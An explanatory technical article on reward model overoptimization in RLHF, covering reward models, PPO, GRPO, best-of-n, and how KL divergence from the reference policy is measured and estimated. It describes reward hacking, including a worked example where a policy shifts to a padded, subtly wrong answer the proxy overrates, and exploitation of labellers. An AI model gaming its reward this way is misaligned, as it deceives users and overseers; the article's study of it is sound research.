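# Measuring how far policy optimization moves outputs away from a reward model's training data

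## What happens to a reward model's inputs when a policy is optimized against it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for fitting a language model to people's preferences in tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers collect human judgements on a sample of responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from a fixed sample of text, but its scores are then used to update the language model, so the model producing the text it scores changes with every update.

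### From preferences to a policy

In this literature, a policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most later work keeps the same order of steps.

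Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, which is both the starting point for optimization and the baseline from which researchers measure divergence.

The next step is to collect preferences. A policy generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller says which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. Comparisons therefore yield more data for the money. The InstructGPT comparisons covered 33,000 prompts.

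The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer gives way to a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

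The reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses with a probability of 73 per cent if it leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over the dataset, where x is the prompt, a is the response the labeller chose and b is the one they rejected. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score. The loss also has no term for responses outside the dataset, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

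Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and uses their scores to estimate how much better than usual each one is, so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO trains to predict the expected score. The objective commonly includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which measures how far the current policy's output distribution is from the reference policy's.

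Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a response's probability under the policy depends on its reward, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

### Four possible responses

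As an example, suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue and only four responses are possible. A is correct but thin, B is correct and complete, C is wrong, and D is very long, repeats itself, and contains a hard-to-spot mistake. The reference policy produces D 1% of the time. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy is optimized against. The gold reward is the score from whatever standard counts as the truth, here a careful human reader.

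For the objective with a KL penalty of strength τ, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues derive in their survey. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / τ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and so more optimization. With invented scores, the formula gives:

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference policy | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
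|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thin | 0 | 0 | 50% | 43.3% | 31.5% | 7.4% |
| B, complete | 1 | 1 | 30% | 42.8% | 51.4% | 32.7% |
| C, wrong | −1 | −1 | 19% | 10.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| D, padded | 3 | −2 | 1% | 3.9% | 12.7% | 59.5% |
| Mean proxy reward | | | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 2.11 |
| Mean gold reward | | | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.87 |

Light optimization helps. At τ = 2 the policy has moved probability from the wrong answer to the complete one, and the mean proxy and gold rewards have both risen. Between τ = 2 and τ = 1 the mean proxy reward nearly doubles while the mean gold reward falls slightly. Researchers call this regime, where proxy reward rises and gold reward falls, overoptimization. At τ = 0.5 most responses are D, and the policy is much worse than the one it started from. The proxy–gold gap, which is proxy reward minus gold reward on the same outputs, has grown from 0.05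 to 2.98.

Best-of-n sampling produces a similar result by a different method. It selects D whenever D appears in the sample, and the probability that D appears at least once in 64 draws is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent.

The reward model stayed the same throughout. It correctly ranks about 97 per cent of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, since D hardly ever appears in them, and a developer checking it on held-out comparisons would be satisfied with it. It correctly ranks about 10 per cent of such pairs drawn from the policy at τ = 0.5.

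Optimization causes an unusual kind of distribution shift because the reward model's own output determines which inputs it gets next. Inputs usually change for reasons unrelated to a model's mistakes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and an image classifier has to read slightly different pictures. Some errors then go one way and some the other. Under optimization, each proxy score is the gold score plus an error, so the factor exp(proxy / τ) equals exp(gold / τ) times exp(error / τ). For D at τ = 0.5, the gold score alone would have reduced the weight to about a fiftieth, but the error of 5 points multiplies it by roughly 22,000. A response that the reward model underrated by 5 points would almost vanish from the policy's output. The errors don't cancel, because overrated responses become more common and underrated ones become rarer. Average accuracy on the original comparisons is therefore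 a poor guide to accuracy after optimization, as Liu and colleagues also point out.

D is a realistic case. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then tested whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6 per cent of the time, against 76.4 per cent for human evaluators. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may extrapolate that rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. They mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

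More comparisons from the reference policy help with D's rarity (only about 20 in every 1,000 pairs contain it). But Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited data of that kind may not be enough. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and training produces the approximation that works best on the reference policy's responses. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of responses, for which another approximation would generally be better. The argument assumes that the reward model is too limited to match the truth everywhere, which seems a safe assumption for human judgement.

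### Where the training pairs come from

Researchers usually measure the policy's distance from the reference policy with KL divergence. Out-of-distribution scores are meant to measure how much an output differs from the reward model's training data. Researchers can measure the resulting error by the gap between proxy and gold rewards, or by how often the reward model misranks pairs of outputs from the current policy.

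The KL penalty used by Stiennon and colleagues directly limits only the policy's distance from the reference policy. It limits distance from the reward model's training data to the extent that the reference policy supplied that data. Stiennon and colleagues come close to treating the two distances as one when they say the penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training.

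In the example above, suppose that half the labelled responses had come from a second language model that often wrote answers like D. The reward model would have had many chances to learn that people dislike them. A policy that drifted towards D would then be far from the reference policy, but its outputs would still resemble the reward model's training data. Now suppose instead that every labelled response had come from a model that never writes anything like B. The reference policy would then produce text unlike the training data 30 per cent of the time even before optimization, when the KL divergence is zero.

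Such mismatches are common in real pipelines, including the early ones. According to Stiennon and colleagues' list of data sources, the reward model they used to study heavy optimization was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, half of them between a human-written reference summary and a model's. The rest came from three generations of supervised policies and from policies optimized against earlier reward models. None came from the fourth-generation supervised policy, which they used as the starting point for PPO and the reference for measuring KL divergence. A policy at zero KL was therefore already some distance from the reward model's training data, though the distance may well have been small because all of these models summarized the same kind of Reddit post. Ouyang and colleagues likewise report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from PPO policies.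 Their PPO prompts came only from users of OpenAI's interface, while the reward model's prompts also included some that labellers had written.

The two distances can differ much more when the preference data is public. PRISM, the dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, records the feedback of 1,500 people on responses from 21 language models. If a developer fits a reward model to PRISM and then optimizes a model that isn't one of those 21, the reference policy produced none of the responses in the training pairs.

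In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO from a single starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Reward models with middling to good benchmark accuracy mostly led to similar final policies, which performed about as well as one trained with DPO. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or when its training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The base model had the stronger effect, but that is not strictly a matter of training data. The effect of the prompts is more relevant to whether a mismatch with the training data matters in practice, although the study measured average performance on downstream tests, not distance from the training data or reward error.

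Some experiments directly control how much of the reward model's training data comes from the initial policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes five training sets in which the initial policy generated the pairs for 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the prompts. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reference policy is the source of all the pairs in the first set but is unrelated to their source in the last, and you cannot tell this from a KL figure alone.

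### A reward model in place of the human

Tracking gold reward through a training run takes many human judgements. Gold reward differs little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each estimate needs many labels, and plotting a curve requires estimates at many checkpoints. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human labellers.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as its gold model. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from a policy, scored both with the gold model, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies by PPO or best-of-n. The gold model played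 no further part in training, but they could use it to score any output at any step, so they could see gold reward rise and then fall as optimization went on.

They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, because raw scores have no natural zero. They also scaled the gold scores to unit variance and recalibrated the proxies against how strongly the gold model preferred one output to another. Without steps like these, subtracting gold reward from proxy reward would be meaningless.

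The argument for the set-up is that the two models differ in size. Ackermann and colleagues describe it as a small model imitating a powerful one, as a real reward model imitates a person's far more complicated judgement. The set-up is less realistic in other respects. The gold model's labels are perfectly consistent, whereas two of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on only 72 per cent of comparisons. Experimenters can add noise to the labels to reduce this difference. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a test that used a public reward model from OpenAssistant as the gold standard and flipped 30 per cent of the preference labels at random. The policy optimized against the proxy trained on noisy labels lost gold reward late in the run, while the one optimized against the proxy trained on clean labels did not.

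Two other weaknesses are harder to repair. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models both used the GPT-3 architecture, and any mistake the two shared would count as correct, so the measured damage would be too small. The set-up also treats the labels as true by definition. If human labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a policy can learn to exploit that too, and a gold model trained on their choices would not detect it.

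## How is a policy's divergence from its starting point measured?

Training steps and sample counts mean different things under different methods, so researchers usually plot gold reward against the KL divergence of the optimized policy π from the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Papers normally report the mean of this divergence over many prompts. The ratio inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely a response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, although the log-ratio of a single response can be negative.

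In the example with four possible answers about the blue sky, the optimized policies are 0.08, 0.39 and 2.3 nats from the reference policy at τ = 2, 1 and 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the padded answer D is about 60 times as likely as under the reference policy and contributes 0.595 × log 59.5, or 2.43 nats. The thin and wrong answers are less likely than before, which lowers the total slightly.

### Two directions

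KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference policy's responses instead and inverts the ratio, so it generally has a different value. Papers on reinforcement learning call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL. The forward KL at τ = 0.5 is 1.6 nats, nearly all of it because A and C have become rare. D contributes only −0.04 because the reference policy hardly ever produces it. The response that did the damage therefore barely affects the forward KL, which is a good reason to prefer the reverse KL for this purpose.

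The reverse KL can stay small even when the optimized policy loses variety. A comment under *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* gives the example of a distribution with two peaks and another that covers only one of them. If the reference policy writes in two styles equally often and the optimized policy keeps only one, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

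The meaning of a reported KL also depends on which policy it is measured from. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on the size of each update implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent version of the policy. That divergence can be small at every update even when the policy has moved far from the reference policy.

### Tokens and whole responses

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the fact that KL(π ‖ π_ref) also breaks down by token. It equals the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in a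 response and averaged over responses drawn from π.

If the policies differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token and responses run to 200 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats per response. Papers report both kinds of figure. Gao and colleagues give values for whole responses, while *KDRL* (2025), which trains a student model to stay close to a teacher, divides the total by the number of tokens in the batch. A reader who mistakes one kind for the other will be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

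Multiplying the per-token divergence by the mean response length gives the per-response divergence, provided that the code summed over the tokens of all responses before dividing by the total token count. This fails if the code first averaged within each response, because a ten-token answer then counts as much as a thousand-token one. Optimized policies tend to write longer responses, which raises the per-response divergence even if the per-token divergence stays the same. At 0.05 nats per token, for example, an increase in mean length from 200 to 400 tokens doubles the per-response divergence from 10 to 20 nats.

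### What a nat means

QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* recounts Kullback and Leibler's original interpretation of the log-ratio as the information one draw provides for telling two distributions apart. Suppose you have to decide whether the optimized policy or the reference policy wrote a response. At 1 nat, a response from the optimized policy typically favours the right answer by a factor of e, about 2.7 to 1. At 10 nats, the factor is about 22,000. A single token at 0.05 nats shifts the odds by only 5 per cent, but such shifts accumulate over a paragraph and can make the source unmistakable even when no single word reveals it. These figures are based on the average log-ratio, and individual responses vary widely around them.

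Divergence can also be interpreted as a degree of selection. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which samples from the reference policy until a response's score reaches a fixed threshold. If a fraction f of the reference policy's responses reach it, the resulting policy is exactly log(1/f) nats from the reference. Keeping only the top half gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, keeping the top 37 per cent gives 1 nat, and keeping about one response in 22,000 gives 10 nats. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may reach 10 nats in a quite different way, but the comparison gives an idea of the scale.

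### Estimating the divergence from samples

Researchers can't compute the divergence exactly for a real language model, because it is an average over every possible response. Instead, they sample responses from the policy, compute each one's probability under both the policy and the starting model, and average the log-ratios. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples, but it is noisy and can be negative when the two models are close.

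Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed two alternatives in a short blog post that much later code follows. Write s for π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x), the inverse of the density ratio. His three estimators, each averaged over samples from π, are:

- k1 = −log s, the plain log-ratio
- k2 = ½ (log s)²
- k3 = (s − 1) − log s

k2 is always positive and has little noise, but it is biased. It works because its average agrees closely with the KL divergence when the two distributions are close. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages zero, since the mean of s under π is 1 (as long as π can produce everything that π_ref can). The added term tends to be large when k1 is low, so the two partly cancel. And because log s never exceeds s − 1, k3 is never negative.

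Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves of equal width, with true divergences of 0.005 and 0.5 nats. k3 was unbiased and had less spread than k1 at both divergences, and it also had less spread than k2 at 0.5 nats, so he concluded that it seemed strictly better. This case has an exact solution, so his comparison is easy to extend to the larger divergences that matter for overoptimization. The first two rows below are his, and the last two follow from the same formulas. Spread is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate, as a multiple of the true value.

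| True KL, nats | Spread of k1 | Bias of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 500% | about 2,200 |

At 10 nats, the ranking reverses. k2 averages 60, and k3 needs an impractically large number of samples to be useful. Nearly every response drawn from the policy has an s close to zero, so k3 usually comes out about one nat below k1. The responses that would make up the difference have extremely large values of s, but they are also extremely rare. The plain average of k1 gets within about half a nat of the true value with a hundred responses.

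Amini and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The plain average gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. k3 gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst samples were negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the tuned model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability, although missing some of the rare samples would also produce it.

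Their test applied k3 to whole responses. Training code usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. At 0.05 nats a token, k3 is back in the range where it works well, at least if the divergence is spread fairly evenly across tokens. A few tokens that have become far less likely could still make the estimate unreliable.

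Amini and colleagues' own estimator avoids the choice. It samples responses as usual, but at each position it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. The models already produce these distributions, so this adds only modest computation. The estimate is unbiased, is never negative, and provably has no more variance than the plain average. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

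All of these estimators assume that the responses were sampled from the policy being measured. Large training systems often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, so each sample must be weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the outdated copy. According to PyTorch's documentation, its per-token k3 function estimates neither direction of the KL divergence when the tokens come from a source other than the current policy. Running k3 on the responses in a stored preference dataset causes the same problem.

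### When the estimate becomes a penalty

An estimator can measure the divergence correctly and still be a poor penalty, because training uses its gradient (the direction it pushes the model's parameters). Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, as in RLHF with PPO, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO. Differentiating the estimate leaves out part of the true gradient because it ignores how a change in the policy changes which responses are sampled.

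Shah and colleagues show that the remaining part averages zero for k1, so adding k1 to the loss contributes noise but does not restrain the policy. For k3, the usual choice in GRPO, the remaining part is the gradient of the forward KL, a result that *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) credits to Tang and Munos. The forward KL hardly registers D in the example, so this penalty limits D only indirectly, by keeping probability on the other answers. By contrast, according to *KDRL*, k2's value is biased but its gradient is correct.

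Shah and colleagues tested the k1 and k3 estimators, each in the reward and in the loss. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an automatic check of the answer as the reward. Only k1 in the reward had an unbiased gradient, and it trained stably and led to better models. k1 in the loss was unstable at several penalty strengths, and k3 in the reward led to collapse. k3 in the loss was stable despite its biased gradient. Two papers with the same "KL coefficient" may therefore have applied quite different penalties, so the coefficient can't replace a measured divergence when comparing published runs.

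Many implementations also clip the log-ratios, replacing anything above a threshold c with c and anything below −c with −c. This stops a few extreme responses from dominating an update. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data does not remove. Their error bound for RLHF includes a separate term for clipping. The error can be large when the policy is far from its starting point. In the bell-curve case, clipping whole-response log-ratios at 5 reduces the estimate of a true divergence of 10 nats to about 4.7, and the estimate can never exceed 5 nats for any policy. Clipping also weakens the penalty where it matters most, because once a response is past the threshold, making it even more likely adds no further penalty.

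### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no trained policy whose probabilities one could look up. Gao and colleagues instead used a formula that they credit to Stiennon and colleagues:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for best-of-n sampling can be derived by assigning each response a quantile u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below it. If no two responses tie and each has negligible probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference policy. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of its quantile is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. Because selection depends only on scores, n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio between the two policies' responses. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over selected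 responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for best-of-n divergence includes neither the reward model nor the prompt, so researchers can place a best-of-n result on the horizontal axis without estimating its divergence. The last column gives d, the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues use for their fitted curves. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance.

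| n | KL, nats | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n soon picks that output almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. In the blue-sky example, best-of-64 is 2.1 nats from the reference policy, while the formula gives 3.2. The true divergence there can never exceed log 100 (4.6 nats), because D had a probability of 1 per cent under the reference policy.

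The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and a δ of one in a hundred million, that limit is 0.02 nats. A typical 200-token answer is far less likely than that, so the formula should be close for long, open-ended responses. Short factual answers are more likely to repeat. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" The formula was already loose at around n = 20 for the prompts with the most predictable answers.

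Ties in reward have a similar effect. Suppose the reward is a checker that marks answers right or wrong, and half of the reference policy's answers pass. Choosing at random among the passing answers moves the policy at most 0.69 nats from the reference, however many different answers there are.

Beirami and colleagues also offer an estimator of the divergence that needs only n and the reference policy's probability for the selected response. It followed the true divergence closely in their numerical examples. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random trials.

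Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025) study a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n candidates at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable strength β. With rewards between 0 and R, they show that the divergence is at most log [n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR))]. When β is zero, the choice ignores the scores and the bound is zero. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n and the bound rises to log n, which is looser than the older formula by almost a nat for large n.

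The formula's error is easy to allow for because it can only overestimate divergence. Any misplaced points on published best-of-n curves that rely on the formula are therefore too far to the right, and the reward at a given divergence is at least as high as the plots show.

### Why this measure

The main reason for using KL divergence is that earlier work had already used it to measure how much reinforcement learning had changed a policy. Most training code also tracks it, because the RLHF objective includes a KL penalty. It matters little here that KL divergence differs by direction, and so is not a true distance, because every measurement starts from the same reference policy.

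A more serious objection is that one number cannot describe how a policy has changed. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without changing either the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. The chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio rather than its logarithm, so it gives more weight to the few responses that have become much more likely. Gao and colleagues found clean trends with KL within any one optimization method, but advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

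## How does divergence grow with training steps or samples?

The divergence of best-of-n grows slowly with n. For large n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is close to log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats. Increasing the divergence from 10 to 20 nats requires raising the number of samples per prompt from about 60,000 to about 1.3 billion. The compute needed for sampling therefore keeps best-of-n fairly close to the reference policy.

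Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. A run like this that is 1 nat from the reference policy after 100 steps would be 4 nats away after 200 and 16 after 400. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach 16 nats.

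Different models can diverge by different amounts over the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one diverged less at equal steps. This result counts against the expectation that a larger policy would learn faster from the same number of updates. They tested only two sizes, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds more widely.

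### Why the growth is quadratic at first

KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when training starts. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, which means that a small change in the parameters first shows up through its square. If training has moved the parameters by a vector δ, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to parameter changes in each direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) bases its analysis of training on this approximation. If every step moves the parameters by the same small vector v, then δ = kv after k steps, and the divergence is k² times ½vᵀFv. With plain gradient steps, v is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the divergence at a given step.

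Divergence grows quadratically only if the updates keep pointing in the same direction. Suppose each update moves the policy 0.001 nats from the previous version. A hundred updates in one direction give 100² × 0.001, or 10 nats. If each update were at right angles to all the others, the squared distances would add up, giving a total of 0.1 nats. Real updates combine a steady push from the reward with noise from the sampled responses. Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth, which suggests that the steady push dominated.

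Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had earlier found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to d for policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They explained this with the same expansion, in which divergence begins with a squared term but reward begins with a linear one. Reward has a linear term because the initial policy had not been optimized for reward, so there was no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. They took the linear relationship as a sign that the small-change approximation holds for most of RLHF training.

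Quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely. F changes as the policy moves, and a policy that already gives nearly all its probability to a few responses can move little further. The reward gradient can also shrink. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that under GRPO, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly contributes nothing to that gradient. Many training schedules also lower the learning rate over time. Any of these makes the curve bend below a parabola, while instability late in a run can make it rise suddenly above one.

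### PPO's limit on each update

PPO compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. In an example from Yu and colleagues with an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit.

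The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit now applies relative to the new probabilities. The token at 0.012 can rise to 0.0144, and after about 25 rounds at the limit it has passed 0.9. With the looser limit of 1.28 that Yu and colleagues chose, this takes about 19 rounds. The limit therefore slows drift from the reference policy but doesn't cap it. Ratios can also exceed the limit within a round, because an update that raises one token's probability can push another token's ratio out of range.

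Gao and colleagues report that divergence grows much more slowly with a well-tuned limit. All their "no penalty" runs used this limit, so the quadratic curve describes PPO with the limit in place.

### The best policy under a penalty

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the explicit KL penalty as a charge for raising the probability of responses that the reference policy considered unlikely. Most papers write its strength as β, which is the quantity called τ in the example about the blue sky. For one prompt, training tries to maximize

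J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The example used the optimum of this objective, which has a short derivation. Define Z as the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

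The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

How far π* is from the reference policy depends on how the rewards are spread. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that curve by exp(r/β) produces another bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards by σ²/β. The weighting depends only on the reward, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the two curves, which is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

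KL = (σ²/β)² / (2σ²) = σ²/(2β²)

Halving β therefore quadruples the divergence. The mean reward rises by σ²/β, or √2 σd, so in this case the increase is proportional to d at any distance. That weakens the inference Bai and colleagues drew from their straight lines, because a policy could stay on the same line even after changing well beyond the small-change region.

Real rewards do not follow a bell curve exactly. In the blue-sky example, the reference policy's proxy rewards have a variance of 0.56. The table compares the four-response optimum with the bell-curve formula's result for the same variance.

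| β | Bell curve, nats | Four responses, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.125 | 17.9 | 4.6 |

The formula works well under a strong penalty. As β falls, the padded answer D, whose score is far above the others, makes the divergence grow faster than the formula predicts. By β = 0.25, D has almost all the probability and the divergence stops growing. The formula matches the actual divergence in that row only by coincidence. The bell curve has no highest score, so its divergence rises without limit as β falls. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula puts the average response 10 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, a score the reference policy would reach about once in 10²³ draws.

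The exponential form also depends on which divergence the penalty restrains. GRPO's usual penalty acts through the gradient of the forward KL, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also finds. Without GRPO's rescaling of rewards, each response's density ratio at the optimum is β/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives D a probability of 82 per cent and is 3.3 nats from the reference policy, compared with 60 per cent and 2.3 nats under the reverse-KL penalty. A divergence computed from σ²/(2β²) could therefore be quite inaccurate for a GRPO run, even if the rewards were exactly normally distributed.

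### How close a finite run gets

PPO only approximates the penalized optimum, and a run may end long before it gets there. Zhang and Ba's equations give an idea of how long it takes. They assume plain gradient steps and a reward gradient g that hardly changes, and they follow one direction in parameter space at a time. Write α for the learning rate and λ for the policy's sensitivity in that direction, an eigenvalue of F. With a fixed reference policy, the displacement after k steps is

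δ = (g / βλ) × [1 − (1 − αβλ)ᵏ]

and the divergence it contributes is ½λδ². Early on, δ is close to αgk. The divergence is then ½λ(αgk)², which is quadratic in both steps and learning rate and does not involve β at all. Much later, δ settles at g/(βλ), so the divergence settles at g²/(2β²λ). That value does not involve the learning rate, and it has the same inverse-square dependence on β as the bell-curve formula.

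The change from one regime to the other takes about 1/(αβλ) steps. The divergence reaches about 1 per cent of its final value after a tenth of that many steps, 40 per cent after the full number, and 90 per cent after three times as many. Halving β quadruples the final divergence but doubles the time needed to approach it. A weakly penalized run can therefore end before its divergence looks any different from that of an unpenalized run.

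Bai and colleagues' runs seem to have been of this kind. They set the coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. With σ = 1, the bell-curve formula would put the optimum at a divergence of 500,000 nats. No real policy would get that far, so the coefficient had little to do with where training ended.

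Gao and colleagues found that divergence levelled off during training under their stronger penalties but kept climbing under weaker ones. Divergence doesn't always approach a plateau smoothly, though. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a standard RLHF run in which the policy overshot, then moved back towards the reference policy as training converged. A developer who stops training when divergence first reaches some target could stop such a run too early.

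*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty coefficient on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful and harmless conversations, and measured reward and divergence at the end of each run. At the exact optimum, a weaker penalty gives both higher reward and higher divergence, so reward should rise with divergence across runs. It did not always do so, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training.

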